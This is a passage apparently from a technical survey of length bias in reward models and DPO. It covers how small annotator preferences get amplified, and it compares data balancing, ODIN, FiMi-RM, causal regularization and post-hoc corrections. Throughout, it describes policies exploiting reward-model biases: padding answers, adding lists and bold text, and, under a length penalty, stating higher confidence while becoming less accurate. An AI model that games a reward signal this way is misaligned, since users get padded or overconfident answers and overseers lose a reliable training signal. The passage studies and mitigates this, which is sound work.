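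Because all lists had been removed from the base data, it contained no examples of a list losing to counteract the 500 new pairs. Length can't be removed from a dataset in the same way. Tens of thousands of ordinary pairs will include many in which the shorter answer won, and these would weaken the effect of a few hundred biased pairs, so we can't conclude that 500 pairs could instil an equally strong length bias. The experiment does show why the average preference in a dataset is a poor guide to what a reward model will learn from it, since a few pairs that isolate a feature can have more influence than thousands in which many other features also vary.

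### From a slight preference to a strong one

Suppose, though, that the reward model makes no mistakes of this kind. Take the 55.7% of WebGPT pairs in which the longer answer won, and imagine a reward that depends only on which of two answers is longer. To match the labels, the reward gap has to be

ln(0.557/0.443) = 0.23.

Training a policy multiplies the odds of the long answer by exp(0.23/β). If β = 0.1 and the two answers start out equally likely, the odds become about 9.9 to 1. The optimal policy then gives the long answer about 91% of the time, even though annotators chose it 56% of the time and the reward model represents their choices exactly.

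The effect compounds if the developer repeats the training with the latest policy as the new reference model. A second round with the same reward and β multiplies the odds of a long answer by 9.9 again, raising the long answer's share to 99%. The problem is starker with best-of-N because it uses only the order of the scores, not their size. If half of a policy's samples are long, the best of four will be long 94% of the time under this reward. The figure would be the same if annotators had preferred long answers only 50.1% of the time.

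Real answers come in many lengths, and a reward that keeps rising with length can push a policy beyond the lengths it started with. Say the reference model's answers average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 60, in a bell-shaped distribution, and the reward rises by 0.23 for every 60 tokens. The optimal policy's lengths then have the same spread but a higher average:

new average = old average + variance × (reward per token)/β = 200 + 3600 × (0.23/60)/0.1 = 338.

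The average answer would then be longer than about 99% of the reference model's answers. In actual reward models, however, Zhao and colleagues found that reward rose steeply with length among short answers, levelled off among longer ones, and sometimes fell slightly among the longest. A policy trained on such a reward gains less from adding length as its answers get longer.

The same exponential factor also enlarges differences in quality, so it doesn't explain why length increases more than quality. The likely reason is that length is easy to change, since a policy that can't solve a hard problem can still write more about it. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues make this argument about formatting and add that the bias grows faster in online training, where the reward model keeps scoring the policy's latest answers. Each batch contains more of whatever scored well in the last one, and no person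 checks the new answers. When the researchers trained a Llama model with DPO on labels from their biased reward models, it used lists and bold text even more than before.

### How length enters DPO

DPO has no separate reward model that could favour long answers, but models trained with it also became wordy. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, were the first to study the problem closely. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on two sets of human comparisons. In the HH-RLHF dialogues, the preferred replies averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In the summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the model's answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data, and many were longer than almost anything it had trained on. Smaller values of β gave longer answers.

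That is what the amplification argument predicts, since DPO aims at the same optimal policy as training on a reward. The implicit reward in DPO offers a further route, however, because a language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = β Σ_t log(π(y_t|x, y_<t)/π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t)),

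where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t stands for the tokens before it. A 400-token answer has 400 terms in its reward, and a 60-token answer has 60.

Suppose training has made every token in both answers 1% less probable than it was under the reference model. With β = 0.1, the long answer's reward is −0.40 and the short one's is −0.06. This gap of 0.34 comes from the difference in length, not quality. The loss is 0.88 if the annotator preferred the long answer and 0.54 if the annotator preferred the short one, and the correction is about 40% larger in the first case. If every token had become 1% more probable, the long answer would have gained an advantage of the same size. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) identified this reliance on length as a fault in DPO itself that can inflate or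 deflate the implicit reward.

Measurements during training are consistent with tokens losing probability. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) plots the DPO loss of 1,000 randomly chosen pairs against the difference in length between the two answers. The loss was large when the preferred answer was longer and small when it was shorter. DPO therefore corrects most strongly towards long preferred answers, and the pairs that would train the policy to be brief have less influence.

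Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, offer a different derivation. They compare how sensitive the loss is to the probability of each answer and find that

|∂L/∂π(chosen)| / |∂L/∂π(rejected)| = π(rejected)/π(chosen).

Longer answers have much lower probabilities, so the loss is more sensitive to the longer answer in a pair. If the annotator preferred that answer, training raises its probability and the policy learns to write longer answers. If the annotator rejected it, training lowers its probability, but this doesn't necessarily make the shorter answer more likely.

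The formula is correct, but it overstates the imbalance. With an average token probability of one half, the ratio for answers of 400 and 60 tokens would be 2 to the power of 340, and a short preferred answer would have practically no influence. But a change to the model's parameters affects each probability in proportion to its size, which cancels the ratio. The loss is therefore equally sensitive to the log probabilities of the two answers. The longer answer still contributes more terms to the update, because it has more tokens and every token in both answers has the same weight. This is closer to the account in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026).

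Liu, Bai and colleagues' experiments provide stronger evidence than the derivation. When they discounted the tokens in each longer answer that went beyond the length of the shorter one, the trained models wrote answers 10% to 40% shorter than ordinary DPO models and scored better on the benchmarks. The surplus tokens therefore caused at least some of the extra length. More capable starting models were less sensitive to length.

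None of this should affect a perfect DPO run, because the implicit reward would match the annotators' choices regardless of how many terms it had. But actual runs train on a limited set of answers and stop early, and Park and colleagues connect the excess length to answers outside the range of the data. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites findings that the implicit reward predicts preferences on unfamiliar answers less well than a separate reward model does.

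Longer answers explain only part of the improvement from DPO. Hu and colleagues compared the Tülu 2 models before and after DPO, at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. DPO improved their win rates even against answers of similar length, though by less than in the ordinary AlpacaEval comparison.

### When curation reverses the bias

The same mechanisms can work against long answers. If curated data made the longer answer lose 55.7% of the time, the reward gap in the earlier example would be −0.23, and a policy trained with β = 0.1 would produce the long answer 9% of the time. Balancing the data by length was enough to give two of Singhal and colleagues' reward models slightly negative within-prompt correlations between length and reward, −0.13 on WebGPT and −0.09 on Stack. Accuracy on WebGPT fell to 52.6%, which suggests that the model had learned little from those labels apart from length, or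 that balancing left too few pairs to learn from.

The recent reward models that penalise long correct maths solutions may be a larger example. Fein and colleagues attribute this to how developers curated the training data. Their explanation is plausible but untested, because they didn't train the same reward model on both curated and uncurated data. A modest excess of pairs in which a concise, good answer beat a wordy, poor one would be enough to cause the effect. A reward model can fit such pairs by learning to recognise good answers or by learning to mark down long ones, and the second is easier.

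Correcting one surface preference can strengthen another. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested a reward model before and after other researchers retrained it on data meant to remove several biases. The share of pairs in which the model scored the version with bold text higher fell from 95.5% to 77.5%. The new data did not specifically address lists, and the share in which the model scored the version with a list higher rose from 68.5% to 84%.

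## Removing length bias during training

Before or during training, a developer can reduce length bias by changing the comparisons, the loss that fits the reward model, or the way the policy learns. Researchers usually judge the harm these changes do by the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons. This measure is skewed, because the held-out comparisons favour long answers about as much as the training data do. On WebGPT, always picking the longer answer scores 55.7%, so a reward model that stops relying on length can lose accuracy even if it judges everything else equally well. It is hard to tell how much of a drop in accuracy comes from no longer relying on length and how much from ignoring people who wanted a fuller answer.

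### Balancing the pairs

Singhal and colleagues balanced their datasets so that longer and shorter answers won equally often within each 10-token range of length difference. They also tried random pairing, which adds comparisons where a rejected answer to one prompt beats a preferred answer taken from a different prompt, so the on-topic answer wins. Their third method, confidence truncation, keeps only the half or so of the pairs on which a first reward model was least confident. The table gives each reward model's accuracy, followed by its within-prompt correlation between length and reward.

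| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70.0%, 0.55 | 80.0%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| With random pairing | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80.0%, 0.43 |
| Confidence truncation | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |

A shortage of data probably doesn't explain why balancing brought accuracy on WebGPT so close to chance. Balancing must discard at least 11% of the pairs (the 55.7% in which the longer answer won minus the other 44.3%), and probably not many more. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) balanced the same dataset for a reward model built on Vicuna-7B, a chat model derived from Llama 2, and accuracy fell by only three points, from 62.2% to 59.1%. So the WebGPT labels contain information besides length, which the first reward model mostly failed to learn.

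Truncation removes the pairs that the reward model finds easiest, to test whether a small set of easy, length-biased pairs causes the model's bias. On WebGPT, this barely changed the correlation between length and reward, so these pairs can't be its main source.

Random pairing was the only change that didn't reduce accuracy, although Singhal and colleagues hadn't designed it to deal with length. It trains the reward model to check the answer against the prompt. It probably also offsets length bias, because the losing answers are drawn from the preferred answers in the data, which tend to be longer.

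A lower correlation doesn't guarantee shorter answers from the policy. On RLCD, the policy trained with random pairing averaged 112 tokens, compared with 94 for the policy trained on the original data. The correlation is measured on answers sampled before the policy changes, and PPO can move to answers that score well for other reasons. Balancing Stack gave the best result. The policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the starting model's 203, and beat those of the standard PPO policy 57% of the time according to the simulated judges. On RLCD, balancing reduced the average to 82 tokens, but the policy won only 44% of the time.

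### Writing pairs that differ in one respect

Balancing can only discard pairs, and the remaining ones still differ in content as well as length. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, used GPT-4o-mini to vary length and content separately. They began with 50,000 pairs in which the longer answer had won. For each answer, GPT-4o-mini wrote versions with the same meaning but a different length, for example by adding or removing filler. It also wrote versions of about the same length with different content, for example by taking out details. A classifier checked whether the rewrites had kept or changed the meaning as intended, and about 940,000 passed.

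Suppose a reference reward model scores a long answer A above a shorter answer B. Kim and colleagues replace A with A′, which has the same meaning as A but is about as long as B, and check whether the model now scores B higher. They also replace B with longer versions. If more than half of the replacements reverse the ranking, they conclude that the original preference came from length. This happened for 47% of the pairs.

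These pairs supply the new training data. In some, B beats A′. In others, A beats A″, a version of A with the same length but worse content. The reward model can't fit either kind by favouring the longer answer, because the two answers in each pair are about the same length.

However, the reference model, not a person, labeled B as better than A′ in the new pairs. Kim and colleagues trust this label because length can't influence it, but a reward model that relies heavily on length may score content poorly even when the lengths are equal. B could also be better than A′ because GPT-4o-mini removed something useful when it shortened A.

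Retraining raised the reward model's accuracy only to about 50%, which is what guessing would achieve. On Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a clearly shorter answer, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. On the first version of RewardBench, a general test, it rose from 48.6% to 50.6%. Kim and colleagues conclude that the correction doesn't harm general performance, but the model had almost no general performance to lose, since its RewardBench accuracy was already close to chance before retraining.

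The policy results are better. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO on the corrected reward had a length-controlled win rate of 37.2% against Llama-2-7B-chat. Training on the uncorrected reward gave 19.0%, with answers almost twice as long. Brevity alone doesn't explain the improvement, because a policy trained on ODIN, another kind of corrected reward model, wrote slightly shorter answers than the 37.2% policy and scored only 12.2%. The retrained reward model must therefore be better at ranking the policy's own answers than its benchmark scores suggest.

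### Giving length its own score

ODIN, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the original comparisons and changes the reward model. Instead of one final layer that produces the score, it has two. One produces a quality score q and the other a length score ℓ, and their sum has to explain the annotators' choices:

P(A beats B) = σ(q_A − q_B + ℓ_A − ℓ_B).

A further term in the loss pushes the length score to follow the number of tokens and the quality score to be unrelated to it. Bu and colleagues, whose own method builds on ODIN, write this term as

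|ρ(q, length)| − ρ(ℓ, length),

where ρ is the correlation over the answers in a training batch. The developer then discards ℓ and trains the policy on q alone, much as the length-controlled win rate leaves out its length term.

ODIN's results vary a good deal between experiments. Bu and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy on WebGPT from 62.2% to 57.9%. Zhao and colleagues found no loss on HH-RLHF with one base model and a gain of 1.4 points with another. Both teams were comparing ODIN with their own methods, so they may have tuned it less carefully.

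A correlation detects only straight-line relationships. If reward rises with length up to 100 tokens and falls after that, the correlation can be zero even though length has a strong effect. The method that Zhao and colleagues propose, FiMi-RM, can handle curves. It starts with an ordinary reward model r and trains a small network f to predict the rewards from length alone, by maximising |ρ(r, f(length))|. It then trains the reward model on

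−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + |ρ(r, f(length))|,

holding f fixed. The two kinds of training alternate every eight steps, because f goes out of date as the reward model changes. The best possible f gives the average reward at each length. If even that f has no correlation with the reward, answers of every length earn the same reward on average.

FiMi-RM had about the same overall accuracy on HH-RLHF as the ordinary reward model, but it was less accurate on pairs where annotators preferred the longer answer and more accurate where they preferred the shorter one. With Gemma2-9B as the base model, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 69.1% on the first group and rose from 47.6% to 66.4% on the second. With Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 80.7% to 73.6% and rose from 56.9% to 65.7%. If annotators had preferred the longer answer in half of the test pairs instead of 58%, FiMi-RM would have been about one percentage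 point more accurate than the ordinary model with Qwen and 3.5 points more accurate with Gemma.

Zhao and colleagues interpret the drop on the first group as the loss of a shortcut, but acknowledge that some of those long answers may also have won because people wanted the detail. Their best-of-8 results suggest that the correction did more good than harm. With Qwen, the average length of the selected answers fell from 148 tokens to 125, yet their win rate against the starting model rose from 73.8% to 76.4% without adjusting for length. The length-controlled win rate rose from 68.3% to 72.6%, slightly above ODIN's 71.4%.

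Equal averages still leave room for a length effect. If long answers get more extreme scores in both directions, the best of eight will usually be a long one. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, therefore try to make the whole distribution of rewards the same at every length. Their ideal is counterfactual invariance, which means that an answer would have received the same reward if only its length had been different. Nobody observes one answer at two lengths, so they settle for making reward and length statistically independent. They sort answers into M bins by length and train on

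−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + λ Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′),

where P_m is the distribution of rewards in bin m and the sum covers all pairs of bins. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. It compares the averages of many different functions of the reward in the two bins and returns the largest squared difference. With a suitable family of functions, it is zero only if the distributions are identical.

This penalty also removes legitimate differences in score. If complete answers tend to be long and deserve high scores, a reward model that doesn't reward length will still score long answers higher on average, and the penalty will lower those scores. A second version, which Wang and colleagues call conditional, compares the bins separately for chosen and rejected answers. Long answers can then score higher overall to the extent that annotators chose them more often.

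Policies trained with either version did better over a range of settings than policies trained on an ordinary reward with a length penalty. Wang and colleagues don't report how accurate the reward models were in this experiment. In another experiment, they planted a link between the subject of a film review and its sentiment, and trained policies to classify the reviews. The conditional version reduced average accuracy from about 74% to 59%, whereas the unconditional one raised it to 88%. So the method's effect on accuracy may depend heavily on whether the version used suits the data.

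The penalties in ODIN, FiMi-RM and causal regularization share a weakness because they compare answers to different prompts. Adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to one prompt doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss, so the reward model can satisfy the penalty by shifting these constants. Suppose three answers to the gift question have 50, 100 and 150 words and rewards of 1, 2 and 3, while three answers to the mortgage question have 250, 300 and 350 words and rewards of 0.33, 1.33 and 2.33. The pooled correlation between length and reward is zero, but best-of-N still returns the longest answer to each question. If there are many prompts and their answers overlap in length, the constants can even make the distribution of rewards the same at every length.

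Actual training doesn't rely entirely on this loophole, since best-of-8 with FiMi-RM selected shorter answers. When Wang and colleagues had their reward models rank 50 answers to each prompt, stronger regularization also moved shorter answers up the ranking. A developer could close the loophole by penalizing the correlation between the reward difference and the length difference within each pair, where the constants cancel.

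### Letting the prompt decide

A request for a tutorial calls for more words than a request for a date, and none of the penalties takes this into account. Bu and colleagues keep ODIN's two scores and add a third output, p, which depends only on the prompt and sets how much length should count:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + p(x) · ℓ(x, y).

The table compares Vicuna-7B reward models trained on WebGPT. The last two columns describe policies trained on each reward. GPT-4o compared their answers with those of the policy trained on the ordinary reward.

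| Reward model | Accuracy | Accuracy, longer answer preferred | Accuracy, shorter answer preferred | Correlation of length and reward | Policy's average length | Policy wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 80.6% | 35.8% | 0.51 | 261 | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 55.7% | 62.8% | −0.11 | 125 | 25% / 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 54.9% | 61.0% | −0.07 | 206 | 28% / 31% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | −0.02 | 228 | 37% / 28% |

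Balancing and ODIN overcorrected for length bias. Both reward models were more accurate when the shorter answer had won than when the longer one had, although people preferred the longer answer more often. The adaptive model kept part of the original bias towards long answers and was the only one whose policy beat the ordinary policy. Its correlation with length was the closest to zero, but it was still 16 points more accurate when the longer answer had won, so the correlation can be a poor measure of length bias.

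The adaptive version did not consistently outperform the ordinary reward model. With Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B as base models, it was less accurate by 1.2 and 0.3 points, respectively. It still outperformed balancing and ODIN in every comparison.

It isn't clear that p(x) measures what people want. Bu and colleagues call a pair "length-sensitive" whenever the longer answer won, so a good result on those pairs doesn't show that the model can recognise prompts that need long answers. In a more direct test, they lengthened and shortened answers from four online forums. The effect of length on the adaptive model's choices varied between forums in roughly the same way as the correlation between length and people's ratings. But p(x) is learned from the annotators' choices, so if padding swayed them on some topics, the model will reward padding there. p(x) also assigns the same weight for everyone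 who sends a given prompt.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, separate an answer's quality from its compliance with a length the user has stated, such as a maximum of 150 words. They first checked how much ordinary reward models use the prompt. When they replaced each test prompt with an unrelated one, the models ranked the two answers the same way at least 85% of the time, and their accuracy stayed at around 60%. The longer answer was the correct choice in 60% of these pairs, so length could account for most of that accuracy.

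Adding length limits to the prompts and relabelling the pairs accordingly taught reward models to enforce the limits, but made them worse at judging quality. Cai and colleagues therefore built comparisons with one answer and two prompts. Let x be the original prompt, x⁻ the same prompt with a limit that the answer breaks, and x⁺ the prompt with a limit that the answer meets. The additional loss is

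−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x⁻, chosen)) − λ log σ(r(x⁺, rejected) − r(x, rejected)).

Each comparison pairs the same answer with two prompts, only one of which states a length limit. Adding the limit should lower the answer's reward if the answer breaks it and raise the reward if the answer meets it. Because the answer doesn't change, the reward model can't succeed by favouring long answers in general. Training needs both kinds of comparison, since a model trained only on broken limits could learn to lower the score whenever a prompt contains a limit, and one trained only on met limits could learn to raise it. When Cai and colleagues left out either kind, most of the benefit disappeared.

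For testing, GPT-4o rewrote each held-out pair twice, once making the preferred answer shorter than the rejected one and once making it longer. Across six base models, ordinary reward models scored 54% to 61% on these pairs, ODIN 56% to 68%, and the response-conditioned models 70% to 73%. In a PPO experiment with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy trained with the response-conditioned reward gave answers less than half as long as the policy trained with the ordinary reward. A language-model judge preferred its answers to the starting model's 49.3% of the time, compared with 40.3% for the ordinary reward.

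The added comparisons repeat the annotators' verdicts as well as teaching the model about length limits, which may explain part of the surprisingly large improvement in its judgments of quality. In these comparisons, the chosen answer with its original prompt always wins and the rejected answer with its original prompt always loses. The method also doesn't determine how long an answer should be when the user doesn't say, which is the usual case.

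### Changing how the policy learns

Singhal and colleagues also tried keeping the biased reward model and changing PPO. Tripling the KL penalty kept answers on WebGPT short, but the policy won only 45% of comparisons with the standard PPO policy. Rescaling the rewards by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation produced answers of 128 tokens on WebGPT and a win rate of 49%, so the standard policy's additional 100 tokens gave it almost no advantage. The policies trained with rescaled rewards won only 46% of comparisons on Stack and 41% on RLCD.

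Stricter measures often stopped the policy from learning. The reward rose only on WebGPT when answers over a certain length were excluded from training, and only on RLCD when a length penalty was used. All the successful runs still produced longer answers than the starting model.

In DPO, a correction can go directly into the policy's loss. Park and colleagues proposed charging α for each token in the answer, so that the policy maximises

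E[r(x, y) − α|y|] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where |y| is the answer's length. Solving for the reward as in ordinary DPO adds α|y| to the usual log-ratio, and the loss becomes

−log σ(β log(π(chosen|x)/π_ref(chosen|x)) − β log(π(rejected|x)/π_ref(rejected|x)) + α(|chosen| − |rejected|)).

When the chosen answer is longer, the last term already accounts for part of the annotator's choice, so the policy has less to learn from the pair. The policy has more to learn when the chosen answer is shorter.

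In the earlier example of a 400-token and a 60-token answer, a 1% drop in every token's probability left the long answer 0.34 behind. With α = 0.001, the new term adds back 340 × 0.001 = 0.34, which cancels the error. But if every token had become 1% more probable, the long answer would have been 0.34 ahead and the same term would have doubled the error, so no fixed α is right in both cases.

Length normalization avoids this by replacing the sum over tokens with an average. SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, also drops the reference model. Its loss is

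−log σ((β/|chosen|) log π(chosen|x) − (β/|rejected|) log π(rejected|x) − γ),

where γ is a margin by which the chosen answer should win. A 400-token answer no longer has a larger reward, positive or negative, merely because it has more terms. Unlike α, however, the average does not discourage length. If annotators prefer long answers, the policy can still learn to write them. Predictable padding can even help. Suppose a 60-token answer has an average log probability of −1.0 per token, and someone adds 60 predictable tokens that average −0.2. The average for the whole answer rises to −0.6, while the sum falls from −60 to −72.

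Cai and colleagues compared the length-regularised loss with ordinary DPO on four models. The regularised loss raised the win rate against each starting model by 0 to 7 points. It shortened answers by 10% and 13% for the two models that had already learned to follow instructions, but lengthened them by 13% and 7% for the two base models. The penalty per token may have been too small for the base models, whose DPO answers were about twice as long to begin with.

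The response-conditioned version of DPO raised win rates by 12 to 22 points over ordinary DPO and shortened the answers of all four models. Its comparisons involve two different prompts, so the normalising term log Z(x) would not cancel in the usual derivation. Cai and colleagues therefore use the joint probability of the prompt and the answer instead of the probability of the answer given the prompt.

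Another approach is to change the labels and keep the DPO loss as it is. Zhao and colleagues used their reward models to relabel 8,000 comparisons and ran ordinary DPO on the results. With labels from the ordinary Qwen reward model, the policy's answers averaged 254 tokens and had a length-controlled win rate of 58.6% against the starting model. With labels from FiMi-RM, the figures were 174 tokens and 62.2%.

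### Requirements and costs

The accuracy changes in this table are relative to an ordinary reward model in the same experiment. None of the reward models had more than 13 billion parameters, so the changes could differ for the much larger models that leading developers use.

| Method | What it needs | What it assumes about legitimate length effects | Reported change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
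| Length balancing | Only the existing pairs | Longer answers deserve to win no more often than shorter ones | −9 points on WebGPT, −8 on Stack and −7 on RLCD (Singhal and colleagues); −3 on WebGPT (Bu and colleagues) |
| Random pairing | Answers to other prompts | No explicit assumption | +1 on WebGPT, +3 on Stack, 0 on RLCD |
| Counterfactual pairs | A language model to rewrite answers and a reference reward model | Words that add no meaning deserve no reward | +2 on RewardBench, from a starting point near chance |
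| ODIN | A second output layer | Quality has no straight-line relationship with length | −4 on WebGPT; 0 and +1 on HH-RLHF |
| FiMi-RM | A small network and further training | Average quality is the same at every length | −0.4 and +0.9 on HH-RLHF |
| Causal regularization | Length bins and a penalty weight | Quality has the same distribution at every length, overall or within chosen and rejected answers | Not reported for length |
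| Adaptive weighting | Two more output layers | The prompt determines how much length should count | +1 on WebGPT; −1.2 and −0.3 with other base models |
| Response-conditioned reward model | Copies of the prompts with length limits | Users who want a particular length say so | +10 to +17 on rewritten pairs |
| Length-regularised DPO | A value for α | Every extra token costs the same on every prompt | No separate reward model; win rate up 0 to 7 points |
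| SimPO | No reference model, but a value for γ | The number of tokens earns nothing in itself, but annotators' taste for long answers may stand | No separate reward model |

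## Correcting a finished reward model and checking the result

Many developers use a reward model that someone else trained, and they often lack the data or computing power to retrain it, but they can still correct its scores. Researchers have published results for four such corrections, which range from a per-character penalty to edits inside the network. All four take little computation to apply, but it is hard to tell whether they worked, because a correction can remove the measured link between length and reward and still make the trained policy worse.

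### A charge per character

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for each character or token:

r_corrected(x, y) = r(x, y) − α|y|.

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) applied a length penalty to 33 reward models, using a value from earlier work, α = 0.001 per character. Accuracy on RewardBench rose by 2.2 points on average, with individual results ranging from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 6.0.

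The right α depends on the scale of the rewards, which differs between reward models. Huang and colleagues also used reward models to rank the language models on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, and compared these rankings with the length-controlled ranking. With the penalty, the rank correlation rose only from 0.868 to 0.869 for Eurus-RM-7b, and fell from 0.893 to 0.718 for internlm2-7b-reward. The penalty also subtracts the same amount for every character, although reward tends to level off as answers get longer.

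### Subtracting the reward that length predicts

Huang and colleagues prefer to estimate the length effect from the scores. They assume that a reward is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(|y|).

They take a large batch of scored answers and estimate r̂(|y|), the average reward of answers of about that length. The difference between two such averages is the gap that length alone predicts, and they subtract it from the actual gap:

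corrected gap = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − [r̂(|y₁|) − r̂(|y₂|)].

Suppose answers of about 356 words have an average reward of 3 and answers of about 53 words have an average of 1. The long necklace answer scores 4 and the short one scores 2.5. The long answer leads by 1.5, but the difference in length predicts a lead of 2, so the corrected gap is −0.5 and the short answer ranks higher.

The averages come from a locally weighted regression. For each length, the method selects a fixed fraction of the batch closest to that length and fits a straight line to the rewards, giving the closest answers the most weight. It then repeats the fit several times with less weight on answers far from the line, so that a few odd scores don't distort the curve. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor, and a few hundred scored answers were enough to estimate the bias.

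The regression needs answers at most lengths and a bias that changes gradually with length. It also assumes, as FiMi-RM does, that long answers are no better than short ones on average. For cases where long answers are better, Huang and colleagues add a constant that lets the developer subtract only part of the estimated bias.

The full correction raised RewardBench accuracy by 3.1 points on average, and changes for individual reward models ranged from a loss of 1.0 to a gain of 9.2. The absolute correlation between length and reward averaged 0.29 before correction, 0.21 with the penalty and 0.02 with the regression.

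The researchers also used the corrected scores to train policies. They took five answers to each of about 60,000 instructions, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and ran DPO on the pairs. Across four combinations of policy and reward model, the regression raised the length-controlled win rate by 7 to 10 points compared with training on the uncorrected scores, and the penalty raised it by 3 to 8. DPO lowered the policies' average score on eight general benchmarks in every case, but by less when the reward scores were corrected.

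### Removing a length direction

The penalty and the regression use only the reward model's output. Fein and colleagues change the activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it reads an answer. They start with pairs of correct solutions to the same maths problem, one verbose and one concise. For each solution they record h, the list of activations that the final layer turns into a score. Subtracting the average h of the concise solutions from that of the verbose ones, and scaling the result to length one, gives a direction p. They then remove the part of h that lies along p:

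h_null = h − α(p · h)p.

With α = 1, the value in the length experiments, the whole component disappears. If the final layer computes the reward as a weighted sum w · h, the corrected reward is

r − (w · p)(p · h).

The correction therefore still subtracts a length term. But the term is now the network's internal measure of verbosity, p · h, multiplied by the weight the reward model gives it, so nobody has to specify how reward varies with word count.

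On the maths problems described earlier, this correction reduced the difference between the pass rates for concise and verbose correct solutions, both for the older reward model that favoured verbose solutions and for the newer ones that scored them lower. Accuracy held steady on concise solutions and did not fall significantly on RewardBench2. The test somewhat favours the method, because the direction p came from similar rewritten solutions.

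A single direction was also enough to reduce a bias against expressions of uncertainty. Before the correction, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. The method did not work well against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or against the reward models' preferences for particular chatbots' styles.

### Overwriting selected neurons

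In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) correct a reward model by changing the activations of individual neurons. They ran 500 RewardBench examples through the model and correlated each neuron's activation with five features of the answers: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. For each feature they selected the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations. When the model scores a new answer, they replace each selected neuron's activation with its median over the 500 examples, so the neuron no longer carries information about the answer. They chose the number of neurons by a search on the same examples. It came to 1.7% of the total in the reward model GRM (2 billion parameters) and 0.085% in FsfairX (7 billion).

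The table shows accuracy for FsfairX, the reward model with the stronger length bias. The RM-Bench benchmark has an easy part, where the better answer is also more elaborate in style, and a hard part, where the better answer is plainer.

| FsfairX | RewardBench, longer answer better | RewardBench, shorter answer better | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | RM-Bench, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
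| Uncorrected | 95.1% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Regression | 93.5% | 86.0% | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Neurons | 95.3% | 78.0% | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that their method avoids the trade-off between the two kinds of pairs, but for FsfairX it does so mainly by changing very little. The regression changes the model too much on RM-Bench. The uncorrected model was 39 points more accurate on the easy part, and the corrected one was 20 points more accurate on the hard part. The overall score stayed at 71.3%, so a developer who looked only at that number would miss the change.

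The neuron method looks better when the reward models label data for DPO. It raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.4 to 4.4 points across four combinations of policy and reward model, and raised the ordinary win rate in three of them. The answers were within about 2% of their length without the correction, so the improvement can't come from shorter answers. The length penalty gave the highest length-controlled win rate in all four combinations, but it also lowered the ordinary win rate in all four. It beat the regression on length-controlled win rate, whereas Huang and colleagues found that the regression did better. A language model judged all these comparisons, and Shinoda and colleagues note that it may have its own biases.

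They also counted style features in the answers of one policy, Gemma 2, after training it on GRM's labels. Answers averaged 0.50 exclamation marks with the uncorrected labels, 0.66 with the length penalty, 0.62 with the regression, and 0.49 with the neuron method. These differences are too small to matter much, but they suggest that correcting for length can affect other features.

### A length penalty with side effects

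Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested for such side effects in reinforcement learning. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters using GRPO, a relative of PPO that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward was

r(x, y) − λ · (tokens/100),

with r from Skywork-V2 Llama 8B and λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They trained four policies at each setting. The table compares training without a penalty to training with the strongest one.

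| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the policy states in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with answers in free text | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The third measure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer comes with higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance level. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and neither did a measure of sycophancy. Policies trained without the penalty kept the starting model's confidence and accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage.

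Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. Training still pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, so once length lowers the reward, the policy gains more from other features that raise it. Confidence is plausibly one such feature, because hedging takes extra words and, as Fein and colleagues found, reward models already give it lower scores.

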